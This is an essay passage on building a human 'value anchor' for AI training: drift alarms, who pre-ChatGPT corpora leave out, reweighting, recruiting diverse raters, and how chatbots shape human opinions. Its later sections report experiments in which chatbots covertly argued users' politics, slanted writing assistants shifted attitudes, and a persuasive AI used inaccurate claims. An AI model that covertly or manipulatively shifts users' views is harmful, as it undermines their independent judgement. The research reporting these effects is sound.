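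They propose training models to follow explicit principles instead of observed behaviour, and using observations of people mainly to inspect and correct a model afterwards. Explicit principles work well for logical consistency but, like Kazeev and Phan's proposed minimum standard, help less with contested questions such as the death penalty.

Experiments give another reason not to train on survey answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned a Polish model on World Values Survey answers from the five demographic groups it had represented worst. Its overall error for those groups fell by about 17%, but the errors partly moved elsewhere, and the worst-represented groups changed from Americans to elderly Chinese people. In the poll experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, models exaggerated whichever side had the majority in their training data, though having them reason before answering largely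 removed the exaggeration. Even with that fix, survey training still treats the majority's answer as the one to learn.

A developer can still use a survey as an alarm without treating any particular result as ideal. Santurkar and colleagues intended OpinionQA for a similar purpose, calling it "a probe rather than a benchmark", and warned developers against simply optimising for it.

### Designing a drift alarm

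A developer could start with 400 questions that have human answers from before ChatGPT, mostly from the World Values Survey and Pew, plus some stories from Scruples. The set should cover many subjects, because Khan and colleagues found that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others. It should also include practical tasks, such as one Khan and colleagues used in which models chose between job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values.

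The developer would keep the wording fixed from year to year and ask each question in several versions, with the options in both orders. For every new model, the developer would measure the distance of its answers from the human answers and from the previous model's answers. The second comparison would catch a change from Model A to Model B in the earlier example, where the normalized distance between the two models is 0.133. The first comparison would miss it.

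Some items would have to stay private, preferably with an outside organisation, so that they can't leak into training data. Private items with pre-ChatGPT answers are hard to find because questions from published surveys are already public, so they would have to come from a survey that was never released. A developer could instead write new questions and collect answers under supervision, but chatbots may have influenced some of those answers. A developer could also use both public items, to compare the model with people before ChatGPT, and private ones, to check that it hasn't just memorised its answers to the public items.

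The threshold for investigating a new model should depend on how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. Suppose the old model's average distance from the survey is 0.150, and repeated runs with different versions of the questions give a standard deviation of 0.004. A new model at 0.165 is almost four standard deviations above the old average, so the developer should investigate. If the new model is at 0.153, the difference could easily be noise.

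An average can hide a large change on one subject, so the developer should also check each subject separately. With 20 subjects and a threshold of two standard deviations, each round of checks has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts this to about 5% but misses more small drifts. The developer should also compare each model with the first in the series, because a drift of one standard deviation a year would stay below the threshold if only consecutive models were compared.

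When the alarm goes off, people have to decide what it means. They would first repeat the test with other wordings. Then they would look for a deliberate cause, such as a new policy that makes the model decline political questions. If there isn't one, they could check whether newer surveys show the public moving the same way. If the public has moved too, they can't tell from the surveys whether AI helped cause the change.

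The people who decide shouldn't be able to hide a deviation from the old answers by training the next model on the test questions. They could instead publish the deviation with their explanation, and let outsiders debate whether the new answers are better.

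## Who and what do these data leave out?

A survey or a corpus can represent only the people whose answers or words it contains. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that any collection of text is a sample of some variety of language. That variety is defined by who produced the text, in what setting and when, even if nobody has identified it. A web corpus frozen in October 2022 is mostly a sample of what people with internet access had published on open websites, in a few languages, before chatbots.

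### Missing languages

English accounted for 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). Only about 18% of the world's people speak it, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The first three columns below come from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models handle 30 languages. The last column divides each language's share of pages by its number of speakers, including second-language speakers.

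| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share per 100 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 11.5% |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72% | 4.6% |
| English | Over 1,500 | 41.06% | 2.7% |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 0.8% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 0.6% |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.5% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.2% |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053% | 0.2% |

Per speaker, Czech has about 65 times as many pages as Arabic. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each have about one page in a million. That would be roughly 3,000 pages for each language in a snapshot the size of the last one before ChatGPT, some of them probably machine-translated.

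People whose language is missing from the data may still be represented in another language. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but little text online, because the Philippine internet is mostly in English, so some Filipino opinion is in the English part of the corpus. There may not be much of it, though. When Dodge and colleagues looked up where the pages in C4 were hosted, 51% were in the United States. The Philippines had 0.1% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%. Many sites use foreign data centres, so these figures exaggerate the imbalance, but foreign hosting probably doesn't account for all of it.

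Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had "always been biased towards English" and asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites. This should improve new snapshots but can't do much for a frozen corpus, which can include only copies saved before its cutoff.

The data also leave out people who came online after the cutoff. The United Nations agency for digital technologies estimates that 6.3 billion people now use the internet, up from 6.1 billion a year earlier (ITU, 2026). It put growth at 2.9% for 2024 and 3.3% for 2025 (ITU, 2025). If the number has grown by about 3% a year since 2022, roughly 700 million more people are online now than when ChatGPT appeared. Another 2 billion are still offline.

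### What filters throw away

Developers remove most of a crawl before training on it, and the filters don't affect everyone equally. C4's developers discarded any page containing a word from a list of sexual terms and slurs. Dodge and colleagues examined the effect with a program that estimates dialect from wording. The filter had removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those classified as White-aligned English.

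Less than a third of the removed documents belonged to groups that were largely sexual in content. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed, and some of the removed pages discussed same-sex marriage, a subject that a value anchor should cover.

Dropping the word list would still leave C4 with very little African American English. The dialect made up only 0.07% of the documents left after filtering, and based on the removal rates, it would have made up about 0.11% without the list. Nearly all of the shortage therefore existed before this filter ran, perhaps because people write in dialect more often in messages and on social media than on the websites that crawlers reach.

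Quality filters can leave people out more subtly. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favours pages resembling books, Wikipedia and popular web articles. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was small. Doubling local home values, for example, raised the average score by one percentage point. But together the effects produced large differences between rich, educated cities and poor rural areas.

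The filter's bias toward certain subjects matters at least as much for value data. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower. For essays from an English exam, the filter's scores depended far more on the question than on the essay's grade, and a question that drew out personal experiences led to some of the lowest scores. A filter like this would tend to keep a columnist's analysis of assisted dying but discard a daughter's account of her father's last month.

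A developer can reverse these losses, since Common Crawl still has the unfiltered pages. The spam would come back with them, so somebody would have to design a better filter.

### Publishers who have withdrawn

Many website owners now refuse to let AI companies collect their text, usually through a file called robots.txt that lists which pages crawlers may visit. The file has no legal force, but the main AI crawlers generally follow it.

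*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three large training sets, including C4. The share of text from sites that completely blocked at least one major AI or archive crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

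Later counts are higher for news but vary with the sample. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one AI training crawler. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* finds that 41% of a broader group of 504 publishers block Common Crawl and about half block no AI crawler.

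News outlets that block AI training crawlers differ in political leaning and factual reliability from those that allow them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets that a media-rating site had assessed. Among politically neutral outlets, 58% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 20% of left-leaning outlets and 4% of right-leaning ones. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55% blocked it, compared with 4% of those rated low.

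Suppose a corpus contained equal amounts of text from neutral and right-leaning outlets. If all the blocking outlets dropped out, the neutral share would fall from 50% to about 30%. A developer who compared the new corpus with an old one might think public opinion had moved to the right.

Common Crawl cites a 2025 study in which obeying robots.txt made almost no difference to a model's general knowledge. This is more reassuring about facts, which many sites repeat, than about opinions. A partisan site and a neutral one can report the same election result and draw very different lessons from it.

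Most AI blocking began after OpenAI announced its crawler in August 2023, so a snapshot from October 2022 still includes many newspapers that have since blocked AI crawlers and would be missing from a newer one. But using it means training on the work of publishers who now object. In FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's educational dataset, more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that now block Common Crawl. A developer who respected publishers' current wishes would have to delete that text, and the old corpus would start to lose the same publishers as the new ones.

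### People who can't pass the checks

Verified data have different gaps. A check that runs online can't reach people who are offline, and they are concentrated in poor countries. In low-income countries 32% of people use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries, according to *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report on ITU figures. If a developer recruited contributors online from two populations of equal size, one in each group of countries, at most about a quarter of them would come from the poorer population.

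A World ID also requires a phone, and only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind.

Identity checks also require documents, which a refugee may have lost. Someone with documents may have good reason not to show them. A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality can write honestly about it under a pseudonym, but a signed promise under his legal name could put him in prison. A personhood credential that gives each site a different pseudonym would suit him better, provided he trusts the issuer, which he probably won't if it is his government.

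Rules that forbid AI assistance exclude some people because of how they write. A woman with a motor disability, for example, might type a few key words and have a language model turn them into sentences. A writing log would show whole paragraphs appearing at once, and a detector would probably flag the text, even if she had checked that every sentence said what she meant. People who use a chatbot to write in a second language have much the same problem. Older detectors also wrongly flagged some of the English they wrote without help.

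In both cases, the developer could ask for what the person produced before using the model. The woman's key words are human-provenance data, and so is an essay in Tagalog that its author later had translated. Collecting these originals takes more work than collecting finished English prose, and the woman's key words may be hard to interpret without asking her what she meant.

Face-to-face interviews would solve more of these problems at once. The person needs no phone, internet connection or written English, and the interviewer doesn't have to record a name. But some people will tell a website things they would never tell a stranger at the door. Interviews also cost far more than collecting web pages.

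### Questions that nobody had asked yet

Some moral questions hardly came up before 2022. Is it wrong to delete an AI companion that a lonely relative has talked to every day for two years? Should a school expel a pupil for making a fake video of a teacher? Recent elections, wars and laws have raised more such questions.

A corpus frozen in 2022 would include some discussion of AI. Fake videos made with AI were already a public concern, and in June 2022 a Google engineer made headlines by claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Science fiction writers had debated the rights of robots for decades. But few people writing at the time had lived with these technologies, so the corpus would contain more speculation about them than experience.

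A language model can still answer such a question without direct evidence, but its answer will depend on what it learned about similar things. For the AI companion, these might include pets, imaginary friends, diaries and films about robots. The choice of comparison can decide the verdict, because abandoning a pet is cruel but throwing away a diary is the owner's business, and nobody whose writing is in the anchor made that choice.

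The closest experimental evidence comes from Daryani and colleagues, who found that current models invented shifts in values for countries where surveys showed very little change. This may mean that models apply a general trend when they lack specific information. However, the study used old questions, so it is only weak evidence of how models handle new ones.

An anchor usually supplies only part of the training data, and when it doesn't cover a new question, the rest of the data fills the gap. In the earlier toy model, the anchor's share for that question is then zero, so nothing limits AI-caused drift on it. This would be especially bad for the moral status of AI, because AI companies have a commercial interest in what their chatbots tell people about it. The drift alarm wouldn't help either, since there are no human answers from before ChatGPT for comparison.

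Developers could study the problem by removing everything about one old issue, such as surrogacy, from a frozen corpus, training a small model on the rest, and comparing its answers with surveys from the same years. If the model came close to public opinion on several such issues, they would have some reason to trust its answers about AI companions. If it didn't, they would need to collect new human judgements on such recent subjects and accept some AI influence in them.

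### Why weighting can't replace people

The cheapest way to correct for an underrepresented group is to give its few members in the data more weight. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of the population but only 20 of a developer's 1,000 raters. Each of the 20 would then count as 10 people, and each of the other 980 as about 0.82.

Unequal weights make a result less precise. A standard formula gives the size of an equally weighted sample that would be about as precise:

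effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,653, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,653, or about 377. The margin of error for estimates about the whole population grows from about three percentage points to five.

The margin of error within the group is still about 22 points, because the group's fifth of the overall result still comes from 20 people. If one of them changes her mind, the group's result moves by five points and the overall result by one, whereas a change by one of the other raters moves the overall result by less than a tenth of a point.

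The arithmetic also assumes that the 20 raters are typical of their group. If they are the ones who had a phone, a passport and good English, weighting gives more influence to an unusual minority. Weighting also can't represent a group with no raters. Text has the same limits. Giving Arabic as many pages per speaker as Czech would mean showing the model every Arabic page about 65 times, which would add no new authors.

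### Recruiting more widely

Two research teams have instead tried to find more varied raters for public datasets. Kirk and colleagues published PRISM in 2024, and researchers at Meta followed with Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment as the largest open multilingual preference dataset.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
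|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | United States, Britain | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| People in those balanced samples | 473 | 2,215 |

Before collecting the data, the Meta team surveyed 15,000 people, chosen to be nationally representative of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as asking for help with a loss, and picked a favourite from four answers that reflected different values. People disagreed widely within every country. The team then put the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

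This is a serious problem for preference data, because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. When the team drew four answers from a model in the usual way, a traditional one appeared among them only 15% of the time on average. Recruiting many religious raters would achieve little if all the answers they saw were secular.

The team fixed this by asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", and a traditional answer then appeared 60% of the time. In tests on PRISM's requests, models fine-tuned on these more varied answers learned traditional and other values much better than models fine-tuned on the original answers. The tests used GPT-4o in place of the raters, so they show what a model can learn from such data, but not how well it would satisfy real people.

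None of Community Alignment's five countries is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. Finding raters in Africa is clearly possible. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* reports a survey of 134 Kenyan data workers, of whom 51 had worked directly for OpenAI and 33 did work that involved checking user preferences. If they were applying a company's guidelines, though, their ratings wouldn't record their own values. The Kenyans most commonly earned $200 to $300 a month, while Community Alignment's raters earned $28 to $90 an hour.

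### Newer voices or less AI influence?

Both datasets include people whom old web text largely misses, but they consist of judgements of model-written answers, collected after ChatGPT's release. A developer who moves a cutoff forward faces a similar trade-off, because each extra year brings in roughly 200 million more internet users but also more text that AI wrote or shaped.

Keeping the old and new data in separate parts would avoid having to choose one date for everything. The old part would stay fixed, and the new part, collected by the developer under supervision, would cover missing groups and new questions. If answers in the two parts differed, the cause could be different people, changing times or AI. To narrow this down, the developer could ask both the new contributors and people from the groups already covered some of the old questions. If people from the groups already covered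 still answered as those groups did in 2021, a difference between the two parts would mostly reflect who had been missing. If their answers had changed, the developer would still have to separate AI's influence from ordinary change, which is harder.

This tradeoff is much smaller for people who are still offline. Interviews now would reach some of the people least represented in web text, few of whom are likely to have ever used a chatbot. They are disproportionately poor and rural, so they couldn't represent everyone else. But their answers would be new and largely free of direct AI influence, and fewer such people remain every year.

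## Does human authorship keep out AI influence?

Someone who writes an essay in a supervised room can still repeat an opinion they got from a chatbot, and no method of certifying new human data prevents this. How much this matters depends on how much chatbots change people's minds and how long the changes last.

### Picking up a chatbot's words

The clearest evidence that people absorb something from models comes from speech, because nobody can paste a chatbot's answer into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). The July 2026 version of the paper covers 737,083 hours of conversation that a program classified as unscripted.

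The team first had OpenAI's models polish texts from before ChatGPT and noted which words became more common, with "delve" at or near the top. They then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed, using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They chose the weights so that the mix closely matched the frequency of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. If the frequency of "delve" diverges from the mix after the release, ChatGPT is the likely cause.

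Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than the control predicted. Its frequency later fell to 15% below the prediction, probably because newer models used it less and people had come to see it as a sign of AI. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than predicted.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

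The researchers conclude that "human language can no longer be treated as an independent external anchor". This is reasonable for vocabulary, but people's views may be harder to influence. People have little reason to resist a word like "mug", while a new view on assisted dying may conflict with their religion or experience. Vocabulary is also a poor gauge of AI influence over time. Science podcasters now say "delve" less than the control predicts, even though more people use chatbots than when the word was at its peak.

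### Slanted writing assistants

Experiments on writing assistants measure users' opinions directly. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, and more likely to say afterwards that they shared its view.

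Newer experiments covered more contested subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two of them, with 2,582 participants. People who saw slanted AI suggestions, including those who accepted none, moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and a disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

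The people who accepted no suggestions typed every word themselves, so a keystroke log would correctly show that their essays were human-written. A style detector would probably classify them as human too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who only asked a model for advice or information wrote essays that resembled unaided human essays more than AI-generated ones.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that opinions change because people writing with an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ideas on the screen. But the assistants in these opinion experiments were deliberately one-sided, so an ordinary one may have a weaker effect.

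### Open argument and quiet suggestion

A chatbot that argues openly can change opinions a lot in one conversation. In a study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people in Britain discussed policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The AI moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters.

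People seldom ask a chatbot to argue with them about policy, though. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a situation closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

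The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved that vote by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader set of questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

One reason is that the covert chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the team had added features to encourage talk about economics. But users who did see one changed their views only slightly more, perhaps because a passing remark has much less effect than a whole conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of the effect over the eight weeks.

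This is fairly good news for anyone collecting new value data. Most contributors have probably heard little from a chatbot on any given political question, so AI's pull on society in the earlier toy model could be weak for most individual issues. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

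But values also come up outside politics. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which practical guidance made up about 29% of ChatGPT conversations. Advice on whether to move an ageing parent into a care home implies a view of what children owe their parents, though the user may not think of it as a moral question. The Community Alignment study found that nearly all of 21 models leaned towards the same values, so people who switch between chatbots may keep getting similar advice. An eight-week experiment on one policy can't show the effect of years of such advice.

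### How long do the effects last?

Researchers have followed people for anywhere from a few minutes to ten months. The table shows how much of the change remained in three of the studies.

| Study | What people did | Change straight afterwards | Change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |
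| Teng and colleagues | Heard arguments for judging an act more strictly | 1.3 points on a nine-point scale | 1.5 points after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | Heard arguments for judging an act more leniently | 0.5 points on a nine-point scale | 0.7 points after two weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Discussed a policy with a persuasive AI | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after about ten months |
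| Hackenburg and colleagues | Discussed a policy with a human persuader | 7.3 points out of 100 | 0.4 points after about ten months, which could be chance |

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring values, because its participants judged acts such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. The study had only 53 participants, and 47 at the follow-up. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so it pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway. The researchers report that this tendency did not explain their results.

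For an anchor, the most useful result is Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that about 85% of the effect of one conversation had faded after ten months. A developer therefore needn't worry much about a single chat that a rater had last year. Raters who use AI regularly are a greater concern, because new conversations can renew the effect before it fades.

### How many people are still unexposed?

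Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots. About a quarter of all adults used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share using chatbots was 33% in 2024, according to Pew's *Adults under 50 are most likely to use chatbots*, though the question was worded differently then.

People who avoid chatbots can still be exposed to AI. Six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results and three in ten said they didn't, so at most about 30% of adults knowingly avoid both chatbots and these summaries. Morteza Dehghani, a researcher at the University of Southern California, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even people who don't use AI are starting to write more like it.

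People who don't use chatbots tend to be older and have lower incomes than those who do. Only 23% of people aged 65 and over used chatbots, compared with 66% of those under 30. Use was 41% among people with lower incomes and 66% among those with upper incomes. At these rates, people aged 65 and over make up about a third of non-users, though they are nearly a quarter of American adults. A sample of non-users would be skewed more by age than by party, since 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots.

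The group of people who don't use chatbots is shrinking, but about seven in ten of them told Gottfried and colleagues that they were unlikely to start within 12 months. The most common major reason for not using chatbots was lack of interest, which may go with different attitudes to work, technology or other people.

### What could a developer do about it?

#### Ask raters about their AI use

The easiest step for a developer is to ask raters how often they use AI and check whether heavy users judge answers differently. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, rated how often they used AI on an eight-point scale from never to daily. The main results held when the researchers repeated their analyses with that answer included.

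Frequency of use is a crude measure, because someone who uses a chatbot every day to write code may never have discussed a moral question with it. Asking whether a rater has discussed the relevant subject with a chatbot would be more informative. People can also misreport their own use. Two weeks after a break from AI, participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues reported using it less than the comparison group did, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

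Even with perfect records, a developer couldn't correct heavy users' answers by subtracting the model's slant, because arguments sometimes push people away from the position they support. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) classified 32 of 62 cases involving one slanted chatbot as people hardening against its position, and none of 68 cases involving a neutral one.

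#### Recruit people who use AI least

A developer could recruit mainly people who don't use AI, but the sample would be older and poorer. Giving more weight to the few young non-users wouldn't make them typical of their age group. Non-users are more useful as a comparison group than as a replacement for everyone else.

#### Return to people who answered before 2022

Comparing new answers with old surveys works best if the same people answered both, as in Pew's American Trends Panel, which surveys its members repeatedly. Suppose support for assisted dying rose from 60% to 68% among panel members who became heavy chatbot users, and from 50% to 55% among those who never used one. The extra three points would be a rough estimate of direct AI influence, though it could be too high if the heavy users' views would have changed faster anyway.

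#### Pay people to take a break

Randomly assigning people to stop using AI avoids the problem that those who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. Zhao and colleagues did this with 625 ChatGPT users who had agreed to go without it for $40 a week. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day, with software blocking more than thirty assistants. The longer break made people slightly less lonely. The study didn't measure values, but it shows that some people will accept such breaks for pay.

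A two-week break probably wouldn't return people to the views they would have held without AI. If the effects in the table faded at a steady rate, two weeks would remove about 8% of the change measured by Hackenburg and colleagues, and about 29% of the change in the social media test. The break would also have little effect on opinions that people had since come to share with their friends. Judging by the precision Velez and colleagues achieved, an experiment would need more than 5,000 people to reliably detect an effect as small as their covert one. Breaks are therefore better for estimating AI's recent influence than for producing clean raters.

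Warning raters about AI persuasion is a less expensive safeguard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings that people read just before talking to a persuasive chatbot. But a warning on the day of the rating task would come too late for opinions the rater formed months earlier.

### Should influence through good reasons count?

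All these measures are meant to remove AI influence, but some of it may be worth keeping. A nurse might change her mind about assisted dying because a chatbot showed her an accurate study of pain relief that she hadn't known about. Her new opinion would be better informed, and excluding it would favour the opinions of people who had never seen the evidence.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) supports this view. It calls rational persuasion, or influencing people by giving them reasons, "in general ethically unproblematic" because it respects their ability to decide for themselves. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes relevant facts and sound reasons from manipulation. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that people have preferences about how their preferences form, and good reasons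 not to want them formed by manipulation.

People can struggle to tell good reasons from bad ones. The persuasive AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think the persuader had made things up.

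Sound arguments also cause a problem if a thousand raters all get them from one chatbot, because treating the raters' judgments as independent counts the same evidence many times. The chatbot might have told them only the true facts that favour one side.

Provenance records can't separate good influence from bad. Suppose a second nurse changed her mind because a chatbot gave her an invented statistic, and both nurses then write essays themselves in the supervised room. Their keystrokes, signatures and proofs of identity would look alike, because these record how each essay was written, not the conversations that influenced the nurses weeks earlier. Full chat histories would reveal more, but collecting them would seriously intrude on the nurses' privacy. They also wouldn't show which claim changed someone's mind, or include what she heard from a colleague who had asked a chatbot.

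A developer could instead ask contributors to explain their views, check the factual claims, and correct anyone who had relied on a false one before asking them to answer again. The first nurse's answer would stand, and the second could reconsider. Plenty of AI influence would remain in the data, including any that came from a one-sided choice of facts, but fewer opinions would depend on mistakes.
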